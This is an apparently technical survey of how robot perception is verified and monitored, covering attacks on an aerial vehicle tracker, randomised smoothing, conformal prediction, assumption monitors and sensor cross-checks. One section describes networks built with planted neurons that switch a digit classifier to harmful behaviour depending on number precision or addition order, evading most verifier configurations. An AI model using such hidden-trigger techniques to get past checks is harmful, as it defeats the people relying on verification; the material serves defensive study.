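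For such an attacker, the largest certified radius on the track is a safe limit, because the total image change can't be smaller than the change within any one window. With radii of 2, 1 and 3, the limit is 3 instead of 6. This limit still doesn't cover changes that disturb the frame alignment or the background image before the classifier receives its windows.

Interpreting a payoff also requires knowing the scale of the pixel values. A Euclidean change of 6.81, spread evenly over the 1,764 values of one window, changes each value by 0.16. This change is invisible if the values run from 0 to 255, because it is well below one grey level, but obvious if they run from 0 to 1, where it corresponds to 41 grey levels.

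### Two repairs

The counterexamples led Huang and colleagues to two changes in the design, a covariance alarm and a group of joint Kalman filters.

The covariance alarm goes off whenever the trace of the position covariance increases from one step to the next. Once the filter has settled, this happens only when the gate is empty and the update is skipped. An attacker can therefore avoid the alarm by leaving a detection of the wrong car inside the gate, because a wrong detection shrinks the covariance as much as a correct one.

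The joint filters address that weakness. The system runs a separate Kalman filter for each car near the tracked one. In every frame, it calculates how likely each detection is under each filter's prediction, then assigns detections to filters starting with the most likely pair, using each filter and each detection at most once. When an unassigned detection near the tracked car lies close to an unassigned detection from the previous frame, the system starts a new filter for it. It drops filters for cars that have moved away.

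Suppose the main filter predicts position 10.2 and a neighbouring car's filter predicts 13.2. The attacker hides the tracked car, leaving only the neighbour's detection, at 13. A single filter with a gate of 3.24 would accept this detection. With joint filters of equal uncertainty, the detection goes to the neighbour's filter, whose prediction is only 0.2 away. The main filter skips its update and continues on its prediction.

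The two repairs complement each other. The joint filters stop the tracker from accepting a neighbour, which leaves the gate empty. The tracker then skips the update, so the covariance grows and sets off the alarm. In the published scene, the combination eliminates all 16 attacked tracks.

| | Robustness minimum | Robustness representative | Resilience minimum | Resilience representative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
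| Single filter | 6.81 | 3.10 | 53.65 | 30.51 |
| Joint filters and alarm | Infinite | Infinite | 53.65 | 30.51 |

### What the infinite value means

When no attacked track is left, no payoff is large enough to cause damage, so Huang and colleagues report the robustness minimum as infinite. They add that payoffs are limited in practice because too much noise makes an image unrecognisable.

The value covers attacks on steps 6 to 8 of one scene by an attacker who can only remove detections. Tracks that the alarm detects also count as eliminated, but an alarm does not correct the estimate, so the robot still needs a response, such as slowing down or switching to another sensor. More precisely, the result is that no damaging attack of this kind goes undetected in this scene.

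The unchanged resilience value of 53.65 is odd given the infinite one. If the repairs eliminate every attacked track, no unrecovered tracks remain, and the same convention would make the resilience minimum infinite too. The 53.65 can only come from the single filter's old tracks.

Huang and colleagues justify keeping it by noting that once the tracker has switched to a wrong car, it has lost the history of the right one, and a Kalman filter cannot recover that history. This is a sensible concern, because a tracker can also lose its car for reasons outside the threat model, such as when the car passes under a bridge. But whether the tracker would recover from an error with another cause is a separate question from whether an attacker can cause a lasting one. Answering the recovery question for the repaired design would require starting the joint filters on the wrong car and running them from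 there.

The joint filters could even make recovery harder. If the main filter is following the wrong car while the right car is still nearby, the right car's detections are unassigned, so after two frames the system starts a new filter for them. The new filter is then assigned the right car's detections in every later frame, and the main filter can no longer switch back by accident. Huang and colleagues propose adding information about the vehicle's appearance or the road network, which would give the tracker a way to recognise its car.

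### Curved roads and false alarms

The joint filters work very well on straight roads and less well when an attack happens on a bend. The motion model assumes constant velocity, so without detections a filter predicts a straight path while the car turns.

If a car takes a bend with a radius of 50 metres at 36 kilometres per hour and the tracker misses it for three frames, the next prediction is about 10 metres, or 19 pixels, from the car. The gate has a radius of about 45 pixels by then, so the car is still inside it. But the tracker will instead choose any detection that is less than 19 pixels from the prediction and has no filter of its own, such as a car that has just pulled out of a side road. A motion model that allowed for turning would reduce the error, and a map of the road could provide the direction of the turn.

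The reported results omit a false-alarm rate, which is a more serious gap for practical use. The alarm goes off after every skipped update, and even with an exact noise model, about one correct detection in seven falls outside the gate. At that rate, about 95% of undisturbed 20-step tracks would trigger at least one alarm when no other detection falls inside the gate. The joint filters leave the gate empty more often, because they no longer let the detections of neighbouring cars fill it.

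The real false-alarm rate may be much lower. Huang and colleagues show an undisturbed track whose uncertainty falls smoothly, which suggests that the filter's noise settings are generous, but one track is not enough to estimate a rate. Requiring two consecutive increases in uncertainty before an alarm would cut the calculated share of tracks with a false alarm from 95% to about 27%, but it would also let the attacker empty the gate for one frame without being detected.

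The search also has to run offline, on a recording whose original track is known. Huang and colleagues call for a faster method that can run during operation, especially for systems with hundreds or thousands of components. In related work, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) notes that network verification generally scales only to networks of modest size, and replaces the network with a table that gives the probability of each output in each state of the system. Applied to a vehicle tracker, this approach would label each branch with the probability that the detector misses the nearer cars, instead of the effort needed to hide them. The analysis would then calculate how likely the tracker is to lose its car under ordinary conditions, without an attacker.

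## Statistical guarantees and run-time monitors

Network verifiers often stop without an answer. Engineers can still calculate how often the network is likely to fail by running it many times on randomly disturbed images or on images with known answers. The result holds with a stated probability rather than for every input. The calculation only uses the network's inputs and outputs, so it also works for networks far too large to verify.

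### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing builds a new classifier g from an existing classifier f. As *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it, g returns the class that f is most likely to output when Gaussian noise disturbs the image:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + e) = c)

Each entry of e is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A small change to x barely changes the distribution of noisy images, so it barely changes these probabilities either. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind. If f outputs the leading class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then g keeps its answer for every image change with a Euclidean size below

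R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, it converts 0.976 into 1.98.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the software estimates it from samples. The table shows the results this would give for the aerial tracker's window classifier with noise of 10 grey levels, at 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies classified as a vehicle | Lower bound on p | Radius R | The same change spread over all 1,764 values |
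|---|---|---|---|
| 990 of 1,000 | 0.976 | 19.8 | 0.47 levels each |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.9931 | 24.6 | 0.59 levels each |
| 100,000 of 100,000 | 0.99993 | 38.1 | 0.91 levels each |

Even if the classifier never makes a mistake, taking a hundred times as many samples enlarges the radius by only about half. More smoothing noise would also enlarge the radius, but only if the classifier still recognises the car. A disturbance of two grey levels on every pixel has a Euclidean size of 84. Certifying against it with p = 0.976 would require smoothing noise of σ = 42, which could easily hide a car less than 10 pixels long. *TSS* (2020), which applies smoothing to image transformations, reports that its certification reduces accuracy on undisturbed images.

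These radii could replace the attack payoffs in the search over attacked tracks, but their risks of error add up. With three detections in each of 20 frames, the search needs 60 radii. If each has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can reach 6%. Higher confidence needs few extra samples. Reducing the total risk to 0.1% lowers the radius for 1,000 unanimous copies only from 24.6 to 22.9.

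The guarantee applies to g, not to the original network f, so it does not cover a tracker that runs f once per window. To be covered, the tracker would have to classify many noisy copies of every window while it operates. With 50 candidate windows and 1,000 copies of each, that would take 50,000 network runs per frame.

Networks that output numbers have no majority output, so *Detection as Regression* takes the median of the outputs over the noisy copies. If the image changes by at most σ, the new median lies between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the original outputs. If those percentiles are within 1 pixel of the median, the measurement can shift by at most 1 pixel.

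Smoothing can also be applied after perception. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024) smooths a network that predicts people's future paths from their past positions. In one scenario, an attack on the past positions moved the original network's prediction by more than 2 metres, while the smoothed network's predictions stayed within the certified bound under attack. In another, with no attack, ordinary errors from a standard detection and tracking model pushed the original network's prediction far off.

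### Smoothing over movements

A radius in pixel values, like a pixel-norm ball, is unsuitable for camera movement. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) instead adds the noise to the parameter of a transformation, such as a rotation angle. For a rotation, the certified radius is then in degrees. If f correctly classifies an image under 990 of 1,000 random rotations with a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the formula gives a radius of 9.9 degrees.

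The formula assumes that two transformations in a row equal a single, larger one. This fails for digital images because the software has to interpolate between pixels. For example, shifting a row of pixels with values 0, 255, 0, 0 right by half a pixel gives 0, 127.5, 127.5, 0, and shifting it by another half pixel gives 0, 63.75, 127.5, 63.75. A single shift by a whole pixel gives 0, 0, 255, 0. Fischer and colleagues offer three guarantees, which bound this error heuristically, for the distribution of images, or for an individual image. *TSS* objects that the distributional guarantee covers only a certain random attack, not the worst case.

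The same difficulty arises with blur. Two Gaussian blurs in a row are equivalent to one stronger Gaussian blur, but two blurs from an out-of-focus lens do not combine into a single blur of the same kind. *GSmooth* (2022) certifies robustness to both kinds, but its certified accuracy is lower for blurs that do not combine in this way.

A moving camera adds a further problem because it reveals surfaces that were hidden in the original image. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) names two methods that certify vision under such changes, camera-motion smoothing and pixel-wise smoothing. Sampling camera positions requires an image from each one. The MetaRoom data set produces these images from dense 3D point clouds of indoor rooms, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. Using the 3D scene rather than another image avoids the repeated interpolation.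 But a robot in operation has only the image it has just taken, so it would need a 3D model of its surroundings to average over nearby camera positions.

In May 2026, Durand and colleagues still called robustness to camera motion an open problem, and described statistical verification as incomplete.

### Conformal prediction

Smoothing protects against image changes up to a certain size, but it does not bound the network's error. Conformal prediction bounds this error using labeled images held out from training.

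An engineer measures the position network's error on 99 such images and wants a bound that new errors exceed at most 10% of the time. An error above the bound is called a miss, which here has nothing to do with a missed detection. The rule is to sort the errors and take the one with rank

⌈(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1)⌉ = 90

The brackets mean rounding up. The 99 calibration errors and the next image's error make 100 errors. If the next image's error is equally likely to have any rank among them, it has a 10% chance of being one of the ten largest, and it can exceed the 90th smallest calibration error only if it is one of those ten. The argument holds for any network and any shape of error distribution.

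A miss rate of 1% requires at least 99 images, and with exactly 99 the bound is the largest error among them. The bound is infinite with 98 images because it would have to be the 99th smallest error, and there are only 98.

Every rank is equally likely under an assumption called exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 100 errors is equally probable. Independent samples from the same conditions satisfy this assumption. It fails if the 99 images come from a sunny morning and the next one from a rainy evening, or if an attacker deliberately chooses the new error. The bound therefore describes ordinary operation and can't replace a certified radius.

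The 10% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected, so the rate for the set actually collected may be higher. With 99 images, about one set in a hundred produces a bound that covers less than 82% of new errors. The engineer can allow for this by choosing a higher rank.

For poses, the engineer can calibrate either the keypoints or the pose estimate. In the example of the sign 20 metres away, the score for each calibration image could be the larger of the two keypoint errors. If the resulting bound is 1.25 pixels and the measured width is 50 pixels, then with 90% probability the true width is between 47.5 and 52.5 pixels and the distance is between 19.05 and 21.05 metres. Alternatively, the score could be the distance error, which avoids converting pixel bounds to distances but requires the true distance for every calibration image.

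### From single frames to whole tracks

A low miss rate per frame can still be a weak guarantee for a track. With a miss rate of 1%, 1,000 tracks of 20 frames contain 200 misses on average. If each of those 200 misses falls in a different track, 20% of tracks contain a miss. If misses are independent, 18% of tracks contain at least one. If the misses fill ten tracks completely, only 1% of tracks are affected, but the tracker has no usable measurement in those ten.

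The frame-level guarantee permits all three patterns. A filter reacts very differently to one bad measurement than to 20 in a row, so the engineer needs a guarantee for the sequence.

One remedy is to score each track by its largest error. The 90th smallest score from 99 independent tracks bounds every error on a new track with 90% probability. The filter's summed impulse response converts that bound into one on the estimate, as long as the gate accepts the same detections as it would with perfect measurements. The bound will be larger than a frame-level one, and the engineer has to record 99 tracks instead of 99 images. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* likewise scores a robot's whole run at once, with the camera moved within a six-dimensional box.

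### A walking robot among chairs

When a robot acts on its perception, its planner determines which images it takes, so a new planner can break exchangeability with the calibration data even if the rooms stay the same. *Perceive With Confidence* (Mei, Dixit and colleagues, *International Journal of Robotics Research*, 2026) solves this by scoring whole environments.

A four-legged robot crosses an 8 × 8 metre room without hitting chairs, using a pre-trained detector that places boxes around obstacles. For each calibration room, the software finds the smallest single distance by which it must enlarge all the predicted boxes so that, from each of 400 possible robot states, they enclose every visible obstacle. This distance is the room's score. Because the score covers the worst of these states, the guarantee does not depend on which of them the planner visits.

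The calibration used 400 simulated rooms, each with one to five chairs, and allowed a misdetection in at most 15% of new rooms. That limit had to hold with 99% confidence over the random draw of the 400 rooms. By a rough calculation, the confidence requirement means using about the 357th smallest score instead of the 341st. The resulting margin was 0.75 metres. A version that averaged over states needed only 0.05 metres, but its misdetection rate exceeded the allowed level at every setting tested.

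A margin of 0.75 metres around every chair would block many paths. The robot therefore combines its images over time, much as a set-based observer does, and treats a place as occupied only if an obstacle there is consistent with every image so far. The guarantee still holds because, in at least 85% of rooms, the enlarged boxes are correct from all 400 states at once. If the 85% guarantee applied to each image separately, combining images would increase the chance of an error.

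In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions, which suggests a true rate below about 3% and makes the method more cautious than the 15% limit requires. When the chairs stood at an angle, boxes fitted them badly and the margin rose to 1.10 metres, so the robot often got stuck. Mei and colleagues then used a different network, which predicts the distance from each point to the nearest surface, and calibrated the distance below which a point counts as occupied. The number of runs that reached the goal rose by 40% according to one part of the paper and 46% according to another, while collisions stayed within the limit.

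On the real robot, the results were less clear:

| Average speed | Rooms | Collisions with the worst-state margin | Collisions with the average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 30 | 10% | 50% |
| 1.5 m/s | 15 | 20% | 67% |

The worst-state margin is clearly better than the average one. But three collisions in 15 fast runs is a rate of 20%, which exceeds the 15% limit. This could be chance, since a robot with a true collision rate of exactly 15% would have at least three collisions in about 40% of such tests. The slower runs do not confirm that the limit is met either, because three collisions in 30 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 24%.

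The real rooms also held four to eight chairs, while the calibration rooms held one to five, so strictly speaking, the guarantee doesn't cover the real rooms. Mei and colleagues used depth measurements to keep the difference between simulation and reality small, but rooms with more chairs come from a different distribution regardless of the sensor.

The figures for the slower runs also imply misdetections in only two rooms but collisions in three, so at least one collision must have had another cause. The safety argument assumes that the robot knows its own position and motion, which the real robot estimated from its camera and motion sensors. An error in that estimate could cause a collision even if the robot had detected every chair.

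Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *IDDMBSE*, use the same construction for a ground robot on rough terrain. They stress that the calibration data must come from states the robot will actually visit. They generate such data by running the robot's full software in simulation, then repeating this with different lighting, clutter and terrain. They treat the allowed miss rate as a design choice, since larger margins are safer but may leave the robot without a path. They show the robot's paths with and without the margins but report no coverage or collision rates.

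In a different test, their software planned routes for three robots using an optimisation that guaranteed that each robot would meet its requirement in the model. It then scored the routes the robots drove with signal temporal logic, where a negative score means a violation. Two robots scored 0.199 and 0.999, but the third scored −0.04, a slight violation even though its plan satisfied the requirement in the model.

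### Monitoring the assumptions behind a proof

A proof about a robot may stop applying to it when conditions change, for example when the lens gets dirty or the noise exceeds the level covered by the perturbation set. Repeating the proof for the new conditions usually takes too long to do during operation.

In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) instead estimate how likely the assumptions are to still hold. Before deployment, they divide the range of starting states and model parameters into small boxes and run the verifier on each one. They take the boxes that pass as the assumption and build a monitor for each part of it, for instance with a particle filter, which estimates unknown quantities with many weighted guesses. Each monitor outputs a confidence between 0 and 1, and they combine these into one confidence in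 the proof's guarantee.

A monitor's confidence values are useful only if they match real frequencies. If a monitor outputs 0.9 on 200 occasions and the assumption holds on 170 of them, the true frequency is 0.85 and the monitor is overconfident by 0.05. If the assumption holds on 190 occasions, the error is just as large but harmless, because the monitor is too cautious. Ruchkin and colleagues introduce a separate measure, the conservative calibration error, that counts only overconfidence, since a missed alarm is worse for safety than a false one.

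If a proof needs two assumptions and their monitors output probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9 that they hold, multiplying gives a 0.855 probability that both hold. This is exact if the monitors are accurate and the assumptions are independent. If the monitors are accurate but the assumptions are dependent, the true probability can be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90. For two outputs of 0.6, the product is 0.36, but the range is wider, from 0.2 to 0.6. When the assumptions tend to fail together, as in fog that violates both, the product is too low, which is safe because it understates the probability that the proof applies. The product is too high when they tend to fail on separate occasions, such as one in glare and the other in darkness.

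When a proof needs two assumptions, averaging their probabilities is riskier than multiplying them. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.9, the average is 0.925, but the probability that both assumptions hold is at most 0.9. Ruchkin and colleagues bound the calibration error of both the product and a weighted average, but they bound overconfidence only for the product.

Even a perfectly calibrated monitor may predict accidents badly if the proof assumed more than it needed. For example, the robot that brakes at an estimated 3 metres from a wall has a perception contract that limits overestimates to 30%. If the estimate is 40% too high, the contract no longer holds, but the robot still stops 0.74 metres from the wall and keeps its reserve of 0.5 metres. An alarm would correctly signal the violated assumption but wrongly suggest danger, since the robot loses part of its reserve only when the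 overestimate exceeds 58%. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore require assumptions whose violation usually leads to a failure.

The opposite mistake is to assume too little disturbance. If engineers verify the system only for a noiseless camera, the monitor will report a violation almost constantly.

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that has to climb a hill and on an underwater vehicle. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. When confidence drops, the system could switch to a backup controller, carry out a recovery manoeuvre or ask a person for help.

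The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how the system responds to an alarm. Over the 1,025 frames of the aerial recording, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame would raise about ten false alarms. That may be tolerable if the tracker responds by searching a larger part of the image, but not if a vehicle responds by stopping. If the tracker loses its car once during the recording and the monitor catches the loss, about ten of the eleven alarms are false.

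### Comparing perception modules

Some faults can't be detected by monitoring a single module. For example, a network may run normally and still produce a wrong answer for an unfamiliar image. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) looks for such faults by checking whether different modules agree. The checks may also compare outputs from different times. A diagnostic graph records which modules and outputs each check involves.

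Fault detection means noticing that something is wrong, while fault identification means finding out what. If a laser scanner (lidar) shows a car 12 metres ahead and the camera network shows an empty road, the software has detected a fault but can't tell which of the two is wrong.

If a radar also reports the car, the camera is probably at fault. The deterministic method by Antonante and colleagues looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the results, which here is one faulty camera. If two faults are possible, the three results are not enough to identify the faulty sensors, because the lidar and the radar could both be wrong in the same way. The same ambiguity arises in secure state estimation. Antonante and colleagues derive the largest number of faults that the software can always identify uniquely in a given system.

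Their probabilistic method can still rank the explanations when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose the camera is wrong in 5% of cases and the lidar independently in 1%, and the two disagree exactly when at least one is wrong. When they disagree, the probability that the camera is wrong is 84%. This may be a reason to trust the lidar more, but the result depends on the assumed fault rates, which could be quite different at night. Another method trains a neural network to predict faults from the diagnostic graph.

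Comparing modules only helps if they fail independently. Many vehicles have a fusion module that merges lidar and camera detections. Agreement between the fused result and the lidar is weak evidence that the lidar is correct, because the fusion module used lidar data. Two camera networks trained on the same data may miss the same car, and comparing their outputs will then not reveal the error.

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitors on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, in a simulator with several realistic failures. Some of the methods were more accurate than common alternatives and detected failures early enough to stop the vehicle before an accident in realistic scenarios. The monitors typically ran in under 5 milliseconds. A car at 20 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in that time, so the monitors add little to the stopping distance. After a failure is detected, the vehicle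 can switch to a fail-safe mode or hand control to a human driver.

The aerial tracker has only one camera, so it can compare frames over time, as the covariance alarm does, but not independent sensors.

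## Judging what a verification result establishes

When a supplier describes a robot's perception as "verified", this may mean a proof about one network on 100 selected photographs, or a search through every attack on three frames of video. Even if the mathematics is correct, the claim can be misleading. The proof may cover the wrong property or too few inputs, the deployed program may compute something slightly different from what was verified, or the robot may fail for a reason that the model leaves out.

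### No formula defines a vehicle

A program that sorts a list has an exact specification: its output must contain the same entries as its input, with no entry smaller than the one before it. The tracker needs a network because no comparable formula takes the 1,764 grey levels of a detection window and returns "true" exactly when they show a vehicle. Engineers therefore have to check the network against a substitute specification. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the international standard on using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, uses the term "proxy specifications" for these substitutes.

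The most common substitute is a set of images that people have labelled. Suppose a person marks a keypoint up to 1.5 pixels from its true position, and a verifier proves that the network's output stays within 2 pixels of the mark. The output can then be up to 3.5 pixels from the true position. To estimate the labelling error, a reviewer can have two people mark the same images separately. This won't reveal a mistake that both make, such as taking the edge of a car's shadow for the edge of the car.

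Huang and colleagues use the tracker's own output without an attack as the reference. If the tracker had already switched to the wrong car before the attack, an attack that returned it to the right one would count as damage. A satellite receiver in a test car or a track marked by hand would provide an independent reference.

A geometric model depends on measurements of the real object, so a reviewer should ask who made them and how accurately.

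Many robustness proofs show only that the answer stays the same, not that it is correct. ISO/IEC call this property stability in one standard, and a draft of Part 3 of that standard defines it similarly.

If a classifier is correct on 90 of 100 test images and provably stable on 80, it could be both correct and stable on anywhere from 70 to 80 of them. The reviewer should therefore ask for the exact number, which researchers often call verified robust accuracy.

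A perturbation set can also be too large. The cars in the aerial footage are less than 10 pixels long, so a 10 × 10 patch can hide one completely. A classifier proven stable under every such patch would be defective, because it would still report a vehicle when the patch hid it completely.

### Coverage

ISO/IEC point out that a proof about one image does not extend to other images in the data set. Properties that hold for all inputs are harder to specify for images, because no one can state the valid range of each individual pixel. They are easier to specify when each input has its own meaning, as in aircraft collision avoidance, where an engineer can state the valid range of every distance and speed.

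If a verifier proves that a classifier tolerates changes of two grey levels in a particular window, the proof usually doesn't cover the same car one pixel further to the left or the next video frame.

Such proofs can still support a statistical claim about other images. If an engineer draws 200 images at random from the operating conditions and the proof succeeds for all of them, then with 95% confidence it would fail for at most about 1.5% of images from those conditions. Each of the 200 results is certain, but extending them to other images relies on random sampling, so the bound does not hold if someone chose the images for their quality or if the robot later works in different weather.

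For a tracker, the reviewer also has to count attack periods. A 20-step track contains 18 periods of three consecutive steps, and the 17 tracks that Huang and colleagues list for their main scene all come from one of those periods.

**Dividing up the pose space.** An alternative to choosing images is to cover every camera pose by dividing the pose space into cells. A pose has six numbers, so the number of cells grows with the sixth power of the number per axis. The table assumes a range of 1 metre for each position axis and 90 degrees for each angle. It also assumes 100 seconds per cell on one machine, the limit for many image tests in the 2025 verification competition.

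| Cells per axis | Size of one cell | Number of cells | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 cm, 18° | 15,625 | 18 days |
| 10 | 10 cm, 9° | 1 million | 3.2 years |
| 20 | 5 cm, 4.5° | 64 million | 203 years |
| 100 | 1 cm, 0.9° | 1 trillion | 3.2 million years |

A thousand machines would finish the second row in little more than a day, but the third row would take them at least ten weeks. Even the smallest cells are coarse for a camera. With a focal length of 533 pixels, a turn of 0.9 degrees moves a distant scene by about 8 pixels, and the verifier must prove the property for every pose in the cell. Dividing brightness and haze into ten levels each would multiply the number of cells by 100.

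Larger cells are feasible if the bounds remain useful on them. For its simulated landings, *Perception with Guarantees* needed at most 5,979 boxes, equivalent to about four cells per axis, because it splits a box only where the approximation is poor. That method uses geometry and a single known target, so the count does not apply to a network that processes street images.

Engineers can also narrow the claim to a smaller domain. ISO/IEC describe a domain by attributes of the environment. In one of their examples, a face must measure at least 40 × 40 pixels, and more than 70% of it must typically be visible for detection. A similar description for the vehicle tracker might limit the car's length in pixels, the height of the sun and the camera's angle. Engineers can then devote many more proofs or tests to the smaller domain.

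The robot then has to detect when it leaves that domain. Concept Paper Issue 2, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) guidance on machine learning in aviation, says the system should monitor whether its inputs stay within the specified limits, in both range and distribution. Range is easier to monitor because a single dark image can violate a brightness limit, while a change in the mix of vehicles shows up only over many images.

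A claim of "100% coverage" may refer to structural coverage, which software testers use to measure how much of a program their tests execute. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this measure is uninformative for neural networks because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can reach 100%.

### The program that actually runs

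Most proofs treat a network's weights and outputs as real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 from the result gives 0. In double precision, the same calculation gives 1.

The order of addition also affects the result. For example, 512 copies of 1/256 add up to 2. If a single-precision program adds them first, then adds 16,777,216 and subtracts it again, the result is 2. If it starts with 16,777,216, adds the small numbers one at a time and then subtracts 16,777,216, each small number is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Graphics processors and software libraries determine the order, which can depend on how many images they process at once and can even vary between runs.

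*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to find inputs that reveal two verifiers to be unsound because of floating-point error. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that theoretical soundness, where a verifier correctly bounds the network's outputs in exact real arithmetic, does not imply practical soundness, where it bounds every output that the deployed program can produce.

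They also built networks to demonstrate the difference. They started with a classifier for handwritten digits and added neurons that calculate sums like those above. The result depends on the precision or the order of addition, and the rest of the network uses it to switch between normal and harmful behaviour. The modified networks classified 98.11% of the test images correctly in an ordinary environment, but only 0.11% in an environment that triggered the harmful behaviour.

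Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations, three of which used β-CROWN, the method behind the α,β-CROWN tool. A configuration passed if it detected the harmful behaviour for all of the first 100 test images.

| What the planted neurons detect | Deployments that activated the trigger | Verifier configurations that found it |
|---|---|---|
| Number precision | 1 of 2 precisions | 0 of 10 |
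| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 environments | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 environments | 0 of 10 |

The precision result is the most worrying in practice, because developers often verify a network in double precision and run it in single precision. The hardest version never caused harm in the environments tested, so it demonstrates a gap in the guarantee rather than a working attack. Szász and colleagues still consider it a weakness of the verifiers, because it is hard to list every order in which a complex environment may add numbers.

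These networks are sabotaged. To plant such a trigger, an attacker must be able to alter the network before verification and must know something about the deployment. In a network that has not been tampered with, rounding usually changes the output very little and matters mainly when the output is close to the decision threshold. Such cases do exist, and Szász and colleagues cite work that produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations.

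If the deployed program always adds numbers in the same order, a verifier that uses the program's order, precision and rounding rule can be sound for it. Szász and colleagues prove this for interval propagation. If the order varies, verification is much harder, and they suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit.

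An engineer can also require a margin for rounding error. A standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error of a single-precision sum of n products, added in any order, to about n × 6 × 10⁻⁸ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,764 products whose absolute values add up to 100, the limit is about 0.01. A proof that the exact sum is at least 0.02 therefore ensures that the computed sum is positive. For a deep network, the engineer must carry these limits through all the layers, which makes them looser.

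For the planted neuron with 512 small numbers, the limit is about 1,000, although the exact result is only 2. A margin calculation would therefore show that the neuron is unreliable without testing any order of addition. The formula does not apply to libraries that compute an image-processing layer with a different algorithm, so those libraries would need their own limit.

Rounding also affects the tracker's comparisons. If a detection lies almost exactly on the edge of the gate, one computer may accept it and another reject it. A search over attacked tracks should therefore follow both branches whenever a detection is within rounding error of the edge of the gate.

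Besides changing a network's precision, developers often compress it or convert it for an embedded processor before deploying it on the robot. The resulting network is a different function from the one they verified. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires applicants to document such changes and show that they do not degrade the network's behaviour. If the hardware or software later changes, the applicant has to analyse which evidence is still valid.

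### Failures outside the model

Huang and colleagues list sensor and actuator faults, denial-of-service attacks and ageing equipment among the causes of failure in state estimation. Their model starts with the detections in each frame, so it does not represent any of these causes.

**Timing.** If the video link drops a frame without notifying the tracker, the tracker's prediction is one frame behind. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 21 pixels per frame, more than the settled gate's radius of 17 pixels, so the tracker rejects the correct detection. Time stamps would solve this by letting the filter predict two steps instead of one.

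Delays can push the total error past the tolerance even when the network's proven error bound is within it. The robot that drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second can safely overestimate the distance by at most 1.1 metres. Suppose a verifier proves that the network overestimates by at most 0.8 metres, but the image is 0.2 seconds old when the estimate becomes available. The robot has moved 0.4 metres by then, so the total error can reach 1.2 metres. In the worst case, the robot stops 0.4 metres from the wall and loses 0.1 metres of its 0.5-metre reserve for wheel slip.

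**Calibration.** In the example of the sign 20 metres away, the software assumes a focal length of 500 pixels. If the real value is 490, the sign appears 49 pixels wide and the calculated distance is 20.4 metres, even if the network marks both edges perfectly. An engineer can include a range of calibration values in the perturbation set, but a later knock to the camera mount may move the true values outside that range.

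**Sensor faults.** Suppose the camera image freezes when the robot is 10 metres from the wall. The network keeps reporting 10 metres, which is correct for that image. The robot should brake when the estimate falls to 3 metres, but the estimate never changes, so the robot hits the wall five seconds later. Every proof about the network remains true. The software could detect the fault by checking whether successive images are identical, because sensor noise normally changes at least a few pixels.

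**Feedback from control.** In the aerial recording, the camera's path is fixed and the images show the whole area regardless of the tracker's estimate. The tracker might recover from a 30-pixel deviation two frames later because the car is still in the image. If a drone instead kept a narrower camera pointed at the estimated position, with a view extending 25 pixels to each side, the same deviation would take the car out of view. A result from recorded video therefore supports a claim of recovery only if the estimate does not influence what the camera records. Otherwise, engineers need a simulation or a model that includes the controller.

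Every model leaves something out, but engineers can write each omission as a measurable condition, such as "images are less than 0.1 seconds old". Someone then has to be responsible for checking that condition. Engineers can usually handle small, continuous errors, such as calibration errors, by including a range of error values in the proof, but a frozen camera or a lost video link needs a monitor and a planned response.

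### What a conditional proof is worth

Defenders of formal verification can accept all of this and still argue that a conditional proof is useful. If its conditions hold, the proof rules out every failure in a defined class, including cases that no tester would have thought of. ISO/IEC similarly say that statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system maintains its performance but that proving it requires formal analysis, and they present the two as complementary.

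The proof can also help after an accident. Suppose a tracker loses a car just as a cloud darkens the scene by 8 grey levels. Investigators can run the verifier on the recorded window. If the verifier proves that uniform brightness changes of up to 10 levels cannot make the detector miss the car, they can rule out the darkening alone as the cause of a missed detection and look at the alignment, the gate or the shadows instead.

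Testing has most of the same limits. Testers also need labels, choose a finite number of images and may overlook a dropped frame. Their one advantage is that they can run the deployed program on the actual robot, so rounding, delays and calibration errors affect the result even if nobody thought of them. A supplier who offers a proof without tests on the finished machine has left out the easiest check on the proof's assumptions.

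Counterexamples depend on fewer assumptions than proofs. If engineers feed a counterexample to the deployed tracker and the tracker loses the car, the failure is real, even if the verifier's model was incomplete. The engineers still have to judge whether such an image could occur in practice. Counterexamples from a model that covered only missed detections led to the redesign of the aerial tracker.

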